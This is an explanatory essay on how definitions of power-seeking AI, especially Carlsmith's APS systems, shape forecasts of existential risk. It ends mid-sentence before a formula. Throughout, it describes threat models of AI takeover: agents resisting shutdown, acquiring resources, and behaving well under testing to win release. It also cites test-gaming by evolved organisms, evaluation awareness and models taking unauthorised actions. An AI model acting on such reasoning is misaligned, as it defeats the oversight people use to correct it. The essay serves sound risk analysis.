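# Definitions of power-seeking AI and how they shape forecasts of existential risk

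## Why forecasts of AI takeover need a definition

Researchers use the term "power-seeking AI" for AI systems that try to gain or keep power their designers did not intend them to have. Companies are building AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. A very capable system with the wrong goals, almost whatever they were, might find money, computing power or influence over people useful for reaching them. It might try to stop anyone from switching it off for the same reason. If this happened on a large enough scale, people could permanently lose control over their own future.

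*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports expert guesses at the probability of an AI catastrophe that range from 0 to almost 100 per cent. Some of the spread reflects real disagreement about machines, companies and governments, but some arises because people are estimating the probability of different events. They may mean human extinction or the loss of political control, caused by any highly capable AI or only by one that far surpasses humans at nearly everything. The best-known attempt to specify the event and the kind of AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

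### Basic terms

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan how to achieve goals, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. For example, it might create files, use websites or hand work to other agents.

An agent's objective is the set of criteria by which it ranks possible outcomes. Nobody needs to have written the objective down. Engineers train most modern systems on examples and rewards, and the resulting objective can differ from the one they intended. Saying that a system "aims" or "tries" to do something implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. Carlsmith uses such words when people can predict a system's behaviour well by treating it as choosing plans that serve its objectives.

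Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. If an AI designed to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price, the loss is unintended but not misaligned, because the objective was fine. Misalignment is more like an employee stealing from the company than an employee giving a bad presentation. Other writers apply the word to the goals themselves. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that, on this usage, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, so misalignment alone need not be a disaster.

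Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Existential risk is the risk of such an event. Extinction qualifies, and so might a future in which people survive but have permanently lost any say in what happens.

A subjective probability expresses how confident a particular person is that something will happen. Forecasters of AI takeover must rely on subjective probabilities because there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a frequency. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, states that there is also no standard method for arriving at these probabilities.

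A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. For events A and B,

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

where the upright bar means "given". If there is an 80 per cent chance that someone builds a certain machine, and a 20 per cent chance that someone builds it and it causes a disaster, then the chance of disaster given the machine is 20/80, or 25 per cent. Read the other way round, the formula allows a forecaster to multiply along a chain of steps, and Carlsmith reaches his estimate by multiplying along six of them.

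### Passive and adversarial harm

AI systems can fail in many ways. Why should power-seeking in particular have become the centre of the argument about existential risk?

Carlsmith explains the need for a definition with the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one in certain storms. This misaligned behaviour may do serious harm, but the harm is limited by the power the system already has, and engineers who notice the fault can take the system offline. If the same AI breaks into outside computers to get more processing power for its calculations, or blocks the engineers when they try to remove it, the engineers face a system that is working against them as well as the original fault.

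A melted reactor causes passive harm. Its contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it does not resist removal or adapt when the clean-up crew changes its methods. A power-seeking agent would do both, and might do them more skilfully than the people trying to stop it. This is why Carlsmith considers power-seeking the most salient route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct other failures before they reached that scale.

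The difference also affects what people can learn from safety tests. An aircraft doesn't change how it flies because it is being inspected, but an agent with a bad objective might behave well under test because passing leads to its release. Testers would then learn little from good results. Carlsmith relays an example from simulated evolution, in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated. He measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomised the test inputs, they evolved to pass the test part of the time by chance.

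Selection alone produced the trick, without any planning by these organisms. The case therefore supports the worry about tests, but it also makes the passive harder to distinguish from the adversarial. Carlsmith concedes the same difficulty for pathogens and computer viruses, which spread and resist removal without the kind of agency he has in mind. He treats them as closer analogies than reactors but thinks they lack intelligence directed at defeating the response.

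Some researchers think the gravest risks from AI need not involve power-seeking. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as separate pathways. They also describe a gradual pathway in which people delegate so much that they can no longer take authority back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humans can lose control through AI-caused disruption without any AI gaining it. Neither point refutes Carlsmith, who presents his argument as one of several versions of the worry. But an estimated probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI excludes these other pathways, so anyone who treats it as the total risk from AI will underestimate that risk.

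### From a chess robot to Carlsmith's report

The idea that ordinary goals could lead a machine to seek power owes much to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In the accompanying talk, published as a transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he gave the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it will rank that outcome as very bad and act to prevent it. It will also try to acquire resources such as energy and matter, because they help with almost any goal.

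This early version also relied on two other ideas, expected utility and self-improvement. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is, and an agent maximises expected utility if it picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Omohundro used a theorem from economics which says that an agent that does not behave this way can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend time and energy going round in circles and end up no better off. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself would look for and remove such weaknesses, and so would come closer to the economist's perfectly rational agent.

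Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro with pioneering work and recast the argument as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, so a highly intelligent agent need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means are useful for so many goals that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, whereas people have good instrumental reasons to file tax returns but no drive to file them. He was also less convinced that agents would seek perfect rationality, since an agent that expects to meet no one who will exploit its inconsistencies may have little reason to fix them.

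Bostrom still centred the paper on superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. He closed with the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. In many situations, it would have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats to itself, which might include human beings. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the argument at length and emphasised the possibility that a single system could get far enough ahead of its rivals to dominate the world.

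By 2021 this version of the argument had drawn much criticism, and machine learning had changed what AI systems looked like. Carlsmith wanted to answer the objections and keep the core of the argument, so he looked for assumptions he could drop.

He dropped superintelligence because the danger does not seem to require it. A system that beats the best humans at hacking or military strategy might be a threat even if it is mediocre at much else. He also did not assume a fast takeoff, a very rapid climb from moderately capable AI to far more capable AI, because he thought serious risks could arise without one. Many systems of similar ability, developed over years, could together push people out of power. He notes that humans have disempowered chimpanzees even though no single human rules the world.

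Carlsmith dropped utility maximisation for a different reason. Real agents, including people, plan towards goals without closely resembling the economist's ideal, so if the argument relied on that ideal, a critic could reject all of it by denying that AI systems would fit. Thorstad still lists this doubt among the open challenges to similar arguments. Carlsmith requires only that describing a system as planning towards objectives, using a model of the world, be accurate enough to predict what it does.

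Carlsmith's argument is harder to dismiss because it does not rely on superintelligence or expected utility. But superintelligence is at least an easy idea to grasp, and expected utility has an exact mathematical meaning. Without them, the argument depends more on its description of the dangerous systems, which uses ordinary words with somewhat loose meanings. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and names muddiness in concepts such as planning and agency as one of his top candidates for ways in which the argument might mislead.

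### The system class and the target event

A forecaster of AI takeover needs to define the system class, which is the set of AI systems the forecast is about, and the target event, which is the outcome whose probability the forecaster is estimating. Carlsmith's class consists of systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. His target event is that such systems, by seeking power in unintended ways, permanently disempower roughly all of humanity by 2070, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Because the date is part of the event, someone who thinks takeover is likely, but only in the twenty-second century, should assign Carlsmith's event a low probability.

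An invented example shows how much can depend on these choices. Anna and Ben hold identical beliefs about the rest of this century. They think there is an 80 per cent chance that someone builds AI that beats the best humans at a few powerful tasks, such as hacking or scientific research, and a 40 per cent chance that someone goes on to build superintelligence. They put the chance of an AI takeover at 20 per cent and think only a superintelligence could take over. They think a takeover would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that AI could not cause extinction any other way. A journalist asks each of them how likely doom is if somebody builds dangerous AI.

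| What "dangerous AI" means | "Doom" means takeover | "Doom" means extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than the best humans at a few powerful tasks | 20/80 = 25% | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| Superintelligence | 20/40 = 50% | 10/40 = 25% |

Anna takes the question to be about extinction caused by the broader class of AI, and answers 12.5 per cent. Ben takes it to be about takeover by superintelligence, and answers 50 per cent. The journalist reports a fourfold disagreement, although Anna and Ben hold the same views. Two people could also seem to agree because both answer 25 per cent, a figure that appears twice in the table, while talking about different machines and different disasters.

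The table also shows that a wider system class does not always mean a higher number. Including weaker systems makes it more likely that someone builds a member of the class, but it can lower the chance of disaster if someone does, because some members are not very dangerous. Carlsmith chose to err on the side of including weaker systems, and he warns readers to remember this when they assign their own probabilities. For a fixed class and date, a narrower target event always gives an equal or lower figure, since extinction through takeover, for example, can never be more probable than takeover.

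Forecasts are easily separated from their definitions when they are repeated. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* gives a 50 per cent chance, attributed to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the podcast behind the story, Christiano gave a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after the arrival of human-level AI, and separately put the chance of AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent. The headline mentions neither human-level AI nor takeover. Similarly, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) places a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, alongside a discussion of estimates of extinction from losing control of superintelligence. Amodei was talking about something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation, including harm done by people, organisations and states.

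Careful definitions reduce this confusion but don't remove it. Carlsmith says that his premises are too loose for a prediction market, and that two people who disagree about one of them may interpret it differently. He considers the overall outcome, permanent human disempowerment by 2070, less ambiguous than the steps leading to it. Someone working through the argument alone can keep to a single interpretation of each premise, but people who compare their answers may have used different ones.

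## Systems with advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith's argument begins with the premise that by 2070 it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. In 2021, he put the probability of this at about 65 per cent. At the end of 2026, two forecasters who agree about everything today's models can do might still disagree about whether APS systems already exist or are some way off, because they interpret the three conditions for an APS system differently.

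### Advanced capability

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when performed at an advanced level. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war or politics. Beating every human at the board game Go doesn't count, because skill at Go doesn't give much power.

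This condition restricts the argument to systems whose power-seeking would matter. It excludes a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, because its owner could switch it off even if it resisted. Carlsmith means systems that people should take seriously, at least in aggregate, as a possible cause of human disempowerment. One system may consist of many smaller ones working together.

He adds that the system should be able to automate the tasks in question more or less fully, which makes the condition harder to meet than it first appears. Suppose a program predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist. It still doesn't automate biology, since people choose the questions, run the experiments and interpret the results. Whether the program fully automates a task depends on how finely someone divides the work, because it does all of protein shape prediction but only one step of scientific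 research.

The phrase "today's world" refers to the world of 2021. Carlsmith explained this choice in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, in a reply to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed a draft of his argument. Carlsmith wanted to allow for the possibility that everyone else will have much better defences by the time APS systems arrive. An AI that could have broken into most corporate networks in 2021 might be unable to break into networks that other AI systems protect. It would still have advanced capability, because the definition compares it with the world of 2021, but it might not have much power.

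A condition is necessary for danger if every dangerous system meets it, and sufficient if every system that meets it is dangerous. Carlsmith says his capability bar is closer to necessary than to sufficient, which is why the class includes weaker systems too. He has not heard of a good threshold that is both, and he doubts that one exists.

This doubt is reasonable because the harm a system can do depends partly on things outside the system. Suppose the threshold is hacking better than any human. A single copy of a program that meets it could do little on a computer with no network connection, while a million copies of a slightly weaker program could do a great deal with access to banks and power stations. Raising the threshold would exclude more programs like the weaker one, and lowering it would include more that are harmless in practice. The example also suggests that Carlsmith's own bar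 may not be strictly necessary, and he says only that he errs in that direction.

Readers who want a more exact threshold can substitute their own. Carlsmith's favourite is the point at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he thinks the danger could arise before then.

### Agentic planning

An agentic planner uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith bases this concept on human beings. For example, someone who wants to cut down a tree might work out the safest way to do it and then follow that plan. She has some idea of what would happen if she cut in different places, and she uses it to choose the action whose result she likes best.

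The argument needs this condition because it relies on power being useful. A system can respond to that usefulness only if it somehow represents the results of its actions and chooses actions on that basis. Carlsmith prefers "planning" to "agency" because people speak loosely about machines. They might say a microwave is trying to warm the food, but they are less tempted to say it is planning to.

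People dispute whether even humans really choose actions by consulting a model and ranking the outcomes. Carlsmith avoids this dispute by requiring only that a system do something close enough to justify predicting its behaviour in these terms. If a friend in New York wants to be in San Francisco on Friday, you can predict that she will buy a plane ticket, and that she will look for another flight if the airline cancels hers. These predictions will usually be right, even if you know nothing about her neurons. Carlsmith applies the same standard to an AI system, whatever algorithm it uses. He then talks as if such systems really do plan, since any remaining difference would not affect the predictions.

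This standard is lenient because it doesn't specify how a system must work internally. But it still excludes many systems that look like planners in familiar conditions. For example, a program that followed a fixed script for booking flights would behave just like the friend until the airline cancelled a flight.

Carlsmith leaves out much that readers might expect in a definition of an agent. A planner need not contain an objective function (a formula that scores outcomes) or maximise expected utility. Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant. It might pursue one thing when a user gives it a task, something quite different an hour later, and nothing in between. It need not plan all the time, just as people pull their hands away from a hot stove without planning to. It might be unable to learn anything new after training or to alter its own code. It might be able only to answer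 questions, and its plans might concern only how to divide its own processing effort. Outsiders need not be able to tell whether it is planning.

Leaving out these requirements makes the first premise more likely to come true. It also makes it less clear that members of the class would seek power on a large scale, because a system with very short-term objectives has little time to gain power and use it. In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith adds requirements of this kind. Some part of the system's motivation must concern the outcomes of its behaviour, over a period long enough for it to gain power and use it. If an AI has to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes, breaking into other computers for more processing power might help in principle, but the AI may not have time to do it. When he writes about AI agents in that series, he generally imagines systems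 that pursue real-world objectives over more than about a month.

The 2025 essay also distinguishes between being able to plan, having one's behaviour driven by a plan, and following through on it. Its class of agents is therefore narrower than the APS class of 2021, although both come from the same author and are used in much the same argument.

### Strategic awareness

A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping different forms of power over humans and the real-world environment. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether those models would let the system work out, about as well as humans can, what would follow from getting extra computing power or from resisting an attempt to switch it off.

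Without this condition, the class would include systems that plan very well but could not recognize a reason to seek power. A chess program might sacrifice a rook to win twenty moves later, but if its model of the world contains only the board, it cannot foresee being switched off or act to prevent it.

Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and Carlsmith gives no minimum beyond the comparison with humans. He points out that some common ways of training AI make it hard to prevent. For example, developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which contains a great deal about money, politics, computers and AI itself.

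### How the conditions apply to particular systems

Carlsmith tests his definition on several real and imagined systems. The table lists his judgments on planning and strategic awareness where he states them, and the other entries are inferred from his definitions.

| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| AlphaGo and MuZero | No, because games give little power | Yes | No |
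| Self-driving car (as of 2021) | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-3 | No | Unclear | Only if it plans using what it knows |
| Model that only writes out plans | Depends how good the plans are | No | No |
| Company run by several AI modules | Yes, if it outdoes the best executives | Yes, as a whole | Yes, as a whole |

A system can reliably produce a result without planning. A thermostat keeps a house at a steady temperature, but it doesn't predict what the heating will do and choose accordingly. Carlsmith takes the example of a forest fire from the researcher Katja Grace. A fire tends to bring about the same kind of outcome in many different conditions, so it meets many proposed definitions of agency. Carlsmith excludes it because it does nothing close to planning with a model of the world.

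AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, chooses moves by working out where different sequences of moves would lead. MuZero, a later program, learns its own model of each game it plays, including chess, Go and old video games. Both programs plan, but neither has strategic awareness, because their models cover only the games they play.

Self-driving cars also plan, as far as Carlsmith understands them. In 2021 he believed, without having looked into it closely, that they combined route planning on a rather sparse map with short-range predictions of what other road users would do. Neither would allow a car to work out what it could do with more computing power. Engineers got cars to drive without much broad understanding of what is going on, though one might have expected driving to require it because people seem to drive that way. Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record of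 inferring the abilities an AI will need for a task from the abilities humans use.

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict human-written text and released in 2020. Carlsmith thought such a system might do something like planning internally to decide what to write, but he pointed out that nobody could tell from the text alone. A language model given the opening words of an excellent business plan may well produce one, but Carlsmith counts it as a planner only if it chooses its words to promote some objective of its own, by considering what would happen if it wrote them.

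A language model that writes plans may still become part of an agentic planner. A programmer could connect it to software that carries out the first step of the plan, gives the model the result and prompts it for the next step. The combined system might then pursue the goal in a way that people could predict by treating it as a planner, even if the language model alone would not qualify as one.

Carlsmith makes the same point with an imaginary company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One AI system predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings, and another generates plans that the first expects to do well. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into smaller jobs and assigns them to other systems. None of these systems need be trying to maximise the company's earnings within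 legal and ethical limits, but together they do, as their designers intended.

People could do some of the work in such a company, such as judging whether plans are ethical. This might be a valuable check on the rest of the system, but only if their judgement constrains what the system does. Carlsmith also expects that as the AI parts become faster and more sophisticated, the slow human parts will increasingly seem to hold the company back.

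### Reviewers' objections

Garfinkel thought the concept of an APS system was much better than labels such as "AGI", but inelegant because each of its three parts needs so much explanation. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he suggested defining an APS system, instead of by these three parts, as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, long-lasting power over its users.

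Carlsmith objected to Garfinkel's test for two reasons. It measures a system's power in whatever world the system operates in, so it would exclude a formidable AI surrounded by equally formidable defences, which Carlsmith wanted to include. It would also include systems that can work out how to seize power but don't use their planning to pursue any objective, such as a machine that only generates plans for others to read. Carlsmith's three conditions are clumsier, but they cover an AI that is powerful by the standards of 2021 and still fails to seize power, which is one of the ways his scenario could avoid catastrophe.

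Garfinkel also asked why planning matters so much. He understands planning roughly as a process in which a system improves how it responds to situations by simulating outcomes, without having to try everything in reality. Carlsmith uses the term more broadly, so that a system plans whenever it chooses actions by modelling their effects, even if it is no better at choosing next time. They therefore disagree about a simple neural network that does not loop back on itself and has stopped learning. Garfinkel could not see how such a network could plan, however large it was, but Carlsmith thought it could in principle run simulations internally and act on the results.

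On either understanding, behaviour can look strategic without planning. In most chess positions it is useful to keep your queen, and Garfinkel pointed out that a program will eventually learn to protect its queen simply by playing enough games. An AI might similarly learn to hoard money or computing power, without any foresight, because hoarding worked during training. He suggested that planning adds the ability to work out something new without practising it in public. He imagined a James Bond villain who can't plan and so has to learn to take over the world the way people learn to ride a bicycle, by trial and error that somebody would notice.

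Carlsmith answered that a planner with strategic awareness can, by definition, notice that power would help and act on it. This is a better reason to expect power-seeking in situations that did not occur in the system's training. But Garfinkel's chess example shows that the definition leaves out AI systems that grab resources from habit, so a forecast about APS systems won't include any disasters those other systems cause.

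Garfinkel also had doubts about the word "objectives", which he thought would make readers imagine something single-minded and relentless. He asked Carlsmith to consider a couch potato who plays video games, runs errands and sometimes thinks about going to the gym before deciding to stay in. This person plans and certainly understands what power is, but hardly seems a threat. Carlsmith agreed that the couch potato has both agentic planning and strategic awareness. He noted that even couch potatoes will take power when it takes little enough effort, since most would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He also argued that the hard part is to build something equally harmless that is much better than humans at science or military strategy. But he conceded that many people who are excellent at science are a lot like the couch potato, and that it isn't very hard to imagine making them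 better scientists without making them more inclined to seek power.

The APS definition covers systems that could recognise the advantages of power. It doesn't specify how much they would do to gain it, so a system can be APS without being dangerous. Planning and strategic awareness, for instance, are ordinary abilities among humans.

Garfinkel's more serious concern was about modular systems. Most of the tasks on Carlsmith's list are things that no single human does. Thousands of people with different skills, using many kinds of software, developed the International Space Station. If AI automates engineering, it may do so through a similar network of specialised systems, in which case it might be more helpful to think about how institutions go wrong than about how a mind does. Problems might come from how people connected the systems and have little to do with how they trained any one of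 them. Garfinkel suggested focusing on unified systems and perhaps excluding loose networks of thousands of separate models from the class.

Carlsmith accepted much of this. In the exchange that Open Philanthropy published, he said that Google is an agent in some sense, but that people who predicted its behaviour by treating it as a very big human would often be wrong. He still kept modular systems in the definition, partly because he didn't want readers to conclude that a modular future would have none of the problems he describes.

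Two other reviewers asked for clearer conditions. The forecaster Eli Lifland wanted to know what exactly strategic awareness is. Thorstad asked the same about agentic planning, and also how wide a system's strategic awareness has to be. That width matters in practice, because an AI that trades shares might understand very well what it could do with more capital but know nothing about governments, police or the people who maintain its computers. It could represent the results of gaining one form of power but not others. Carlsmith's definition refers to "different forms of power" and to "reasonable accuracy", which leaves unclear whether such a system is strategically aware.

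### The leading models of late 2026

In 2021, Carlsmith thought that the AI systems of the day lacked the ability to plan, strategic awareness, or both. AI systems have changed a great deal since then. One of the strongest publicly available systems is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic supplies to approved organisations without the same restrictions on cybersecurity and biology.

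**Capability.** Persuasion is on Carlsmith's list, and there is direct evidence that AI beats highly skilled humans at it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An AI can also conduct a persuasive conversation from start to finish without human help. Someone who thinks the relevant task is running a political campaign could reply that winning an argument is only a small part of that task.

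The results in science and mathematics are similarly impressive and hard to classify. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. They also took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, turning it into a form that a computer can check. Solving an open problem is a good sign of outperforming the best humans, because experts had not managed it. But research also includes deciding which problems are worth solving, and these examples are weak evidence of that ability.

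A system can outperform specialists on one project and still be a poor substitute for them over a year's work. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had trained a scientific model that outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science* and was 100 times smaller. Three months later, Anthropic judged the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, to be well below its own human researchers at AI research and development, and not yet able to replace rare experts in biology.

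The same September assessment describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's strongest models in security so far. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed the earlier Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the security tests. This shows rapid progress, but Carlsmith's definition requires a comparison with the best human hackers, and outperforming an older model doesn't show how Mythos 5.1 compares with them.

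The most useful measure of full automation is the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), for which Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often the AI's work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025, and Anthropic reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 about a year later. Despite this large rise, the model still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects. The index isn't an exact test of Carlsmith's condition, since most freelance work gives nobody significant power and the AI is compared with ordinary professionals rather than the best humans in the world.

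The leading models meet the capability condition if they only have to beat the best humans at some tasks of the right kind. Persuasion is the clearest example. They probably don't meet it yet if they must also automate something as broad as scientific research. Carlsmith's text supports both readings, because his examples are broad tasks but he requires only "some set" of them.

Safeguards may also affect whether a model counts as an APS system. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If hacking were the only powerful task at which the model excelled, Mythos might be an APS system while Fable was not. This would not affect Carlsmith's first premise, which concerns whether people are able to build APS systems, because building Mythos would already show that they can.

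**Planning.** The case for agentic planning is stronger. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith already thought that existing AI agents could care about outcomes, make plans, let those plans drive their behaviour and carry them out consistently enough, "at least in weak forms". Agents in late 2026 work for much longer. A system that spends 30 hours formalising a famous proof has to divide the work into parts, notice when an approach fails and try something else. People can predict this behaviour by supposing that the system wants to finish the proof.

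Under Carlsmith's standard, the claim that a language model only imitates plans in its training data is an objection only if it leads to different predictions. A model that only imitates should go wrong in situations unlike any in that data, so success on problems that nobody had solved before makes the claim less convincing.

Garfinkel was more specific in his review for Open Philanthropy, writing that the most relevant evidence for planning would be models that perform dramatically better when they have more time to think. Developers now let users choose how much effort a model spends on a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 did best at its "high" effort setting on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic had first reported that it did best at maximum effort, then corrected this. Extra thinking thus seems to have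 helped only up to a point on this test. This fits Garfinkel's idea of planning reasonably well, though one benchmark can't show how dramatic the effect is in general.

**Strategic awareness.** Leading chatbots can explain in detail what an AI could do with more computing power or what would happen if it resisted being switched off. These answers are strong evidence that they have the relevant knowledge, but Carlsmith also requires that a system use this knowledge in making its plans. A model's answers in a conversation about power don't show whether it uses that knowledge to plan other tasks, such as fixing someone's software.

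Tests of evaluation awareness come closer, because they concern what a model believes about its own situation while it works. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, which is not among its most capable models, was significantly more likely than earlier models to express awareness that it was being tested. A system that recognises a test knows something about the people who built it and what they are trying to find out. That knowledge would be useful for gaining power, but it isn't the same as understanding what power would bring, and a model might notice a test without changing its plans.

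Being able to recognise a route to power is also different from actually considering it. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who knows enough to embezzle money from her company but has never thought of doing so, and who would reject the idea at once if it occurred to her. In 2025 he found it harder to say whether existing AI agents consider such options than whether they can plan. The 2021 definition doesn't require systems to consider them, so models may meet it on this point while falling short of the more demanding conditions in the essay. Some models have taken unauthorised actions in tests and in use, which suggests that the options do sometimes occur to them, but these actions are evidence about power-seeking itself as much as about awareness.

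### The first premise after 2026

Carlsmith's first premise has already come true, more than forty years before its 2070 deadline, on the more generous reading of the capability condition and if strategic awareness means knowledge that a planner can draw on. Such systems are financially feasible, since Anthropic sells the use of Fable 5.2 for 8 dollars per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and 40 dollars per million that it writes. On the stricter reading, which requires AI to automate whole fields such as engineering or research, the premise is still a forecast, but 65 per cent looks too low. Performance on freelance projects rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year, which leaves plenty of time for the rest before 2070.

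It is tempting to update the final estimate by simply replacing 65 per cent with 100 per cent. Carlsmith's original figure of about 5 per cent for the whole argument would then become

5% ÷ 0.65 ≈ 8%.

This calculation is right only if the probabilities of all the later steps stay the same, and there is little reason to think they would. Carlsmith estimated those steps on the assumption that APS systems would become possible before 2070. If they became possible in 2026, people would have decades longer both to build dangerous ones and to learn how to control them. The generous reading also counts some fairly weak systems as APS. A forecaster who accepts it would be mistaken to take a probability of disaster meant for a machine that can run a research laboratory and apply it to a persuasive chatbot.

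The low bar also means that, if APS systems already exist, the absence of a takeover is only weak evidence against Carlsmith's argument, because he deliberately included systems that might not be very threatening. In 2021, people asking whether strategically aware planners would seek power had to reason about machines that didn't exist. Researchers on both sides of the argument can now run experiments on systems that are in the class or close to it, provided they can agree on what would count as seeking power.

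## What power is and what counts as seeking it

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean anything that, in a particular environment, is useful to agents with many different goals. Money, for example, is useful both to someone who wants to cure a disease and to someone who wants to start a war. Computing power, energy, skilled workers and influence over people are useful in the same way.

The environment matters because something useful in one place can be useless in another. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The players earned rewards only for hiding or seeking successfully, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders even learned to lock away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences.

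Power can also mean having options. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that serves its goals, whatever they are. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be less misleading than "power-seeking", which makes people think of greed and ambition.

Bostrom, following Omohundro, listed several goals that would be useful to almost any agent: staying in existence, keeping its present goals, improving its own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that many if not all such goals are forms of power. On his definition, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. Staying in existence gives an agent more power in this sense because it can usually get the same result as if it had ceased to exist by doing nothing, and it has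 other options as well. Free information never removes an option either, since the agent can ignore it.

Keeping one's present goals fits this definition less well. If engineers rewrite an agent's goals, it can still do everything it could do before. It has lost power only relative to its old goals, because it no longer uses its abilities to pursue them.

### Power over other people

None of these definitions requires an agent to have power over anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would defer. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. An AI could gain power just as harmlessly by learning some chemistry or putting solar panels on land that nobody wanted.

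This changes when people want different things and won't give way, because I can be sure of getting my toppings only if you can't stop me. Tarsney thinks power must then be at least partly zero-sum, but he leaves open exactly when this happens. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) similarly say in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power tends to disempower others.

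An AI can also reduce people's power without seeking any for itself. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help one person in a small grid world while a bystander pursued other goals. They measured each person's power by how much that person's actions influenced later events. In 27 to 96 per cent of the environments, depending on the conditions, the trained assistant left the bystander with less power than a reference assistant did, such as one that acted at random. The researchers had not given the assistant any goal concerning the bystander. An office scheduling assistant might similarly reduce other employees' power by repeatedly booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager. But some helpful actions harm nobody, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

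Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures the two kinds of power separately in a model where an AI can only give advice. The person's power is what they can still guarantee for themselves whatever the AI says, and the AI's power is how far its messages can change what would otherwise have happened. For example, someone who follows driving directions for a year without checking them may become unable to find the way alone. She wants to go to the same places as before, but the AI has more influence over how she gets there. Oberman proves that greater reliance never reduces the AI's power or increases the person's, provided the AI can recommend anything the person might have done anyway.

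The pizza and driving directions examples show why arguing that AI systems will seek power is not enough to establish that they will seek power over people. Thorstad points out that an agent whose goal is to benefit humanity or save the whales might try to put itself in the best position to achieve it.

### A formal measure of power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states one step at a time by choosing actions. A reward function R gives each state a number, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Their formula is

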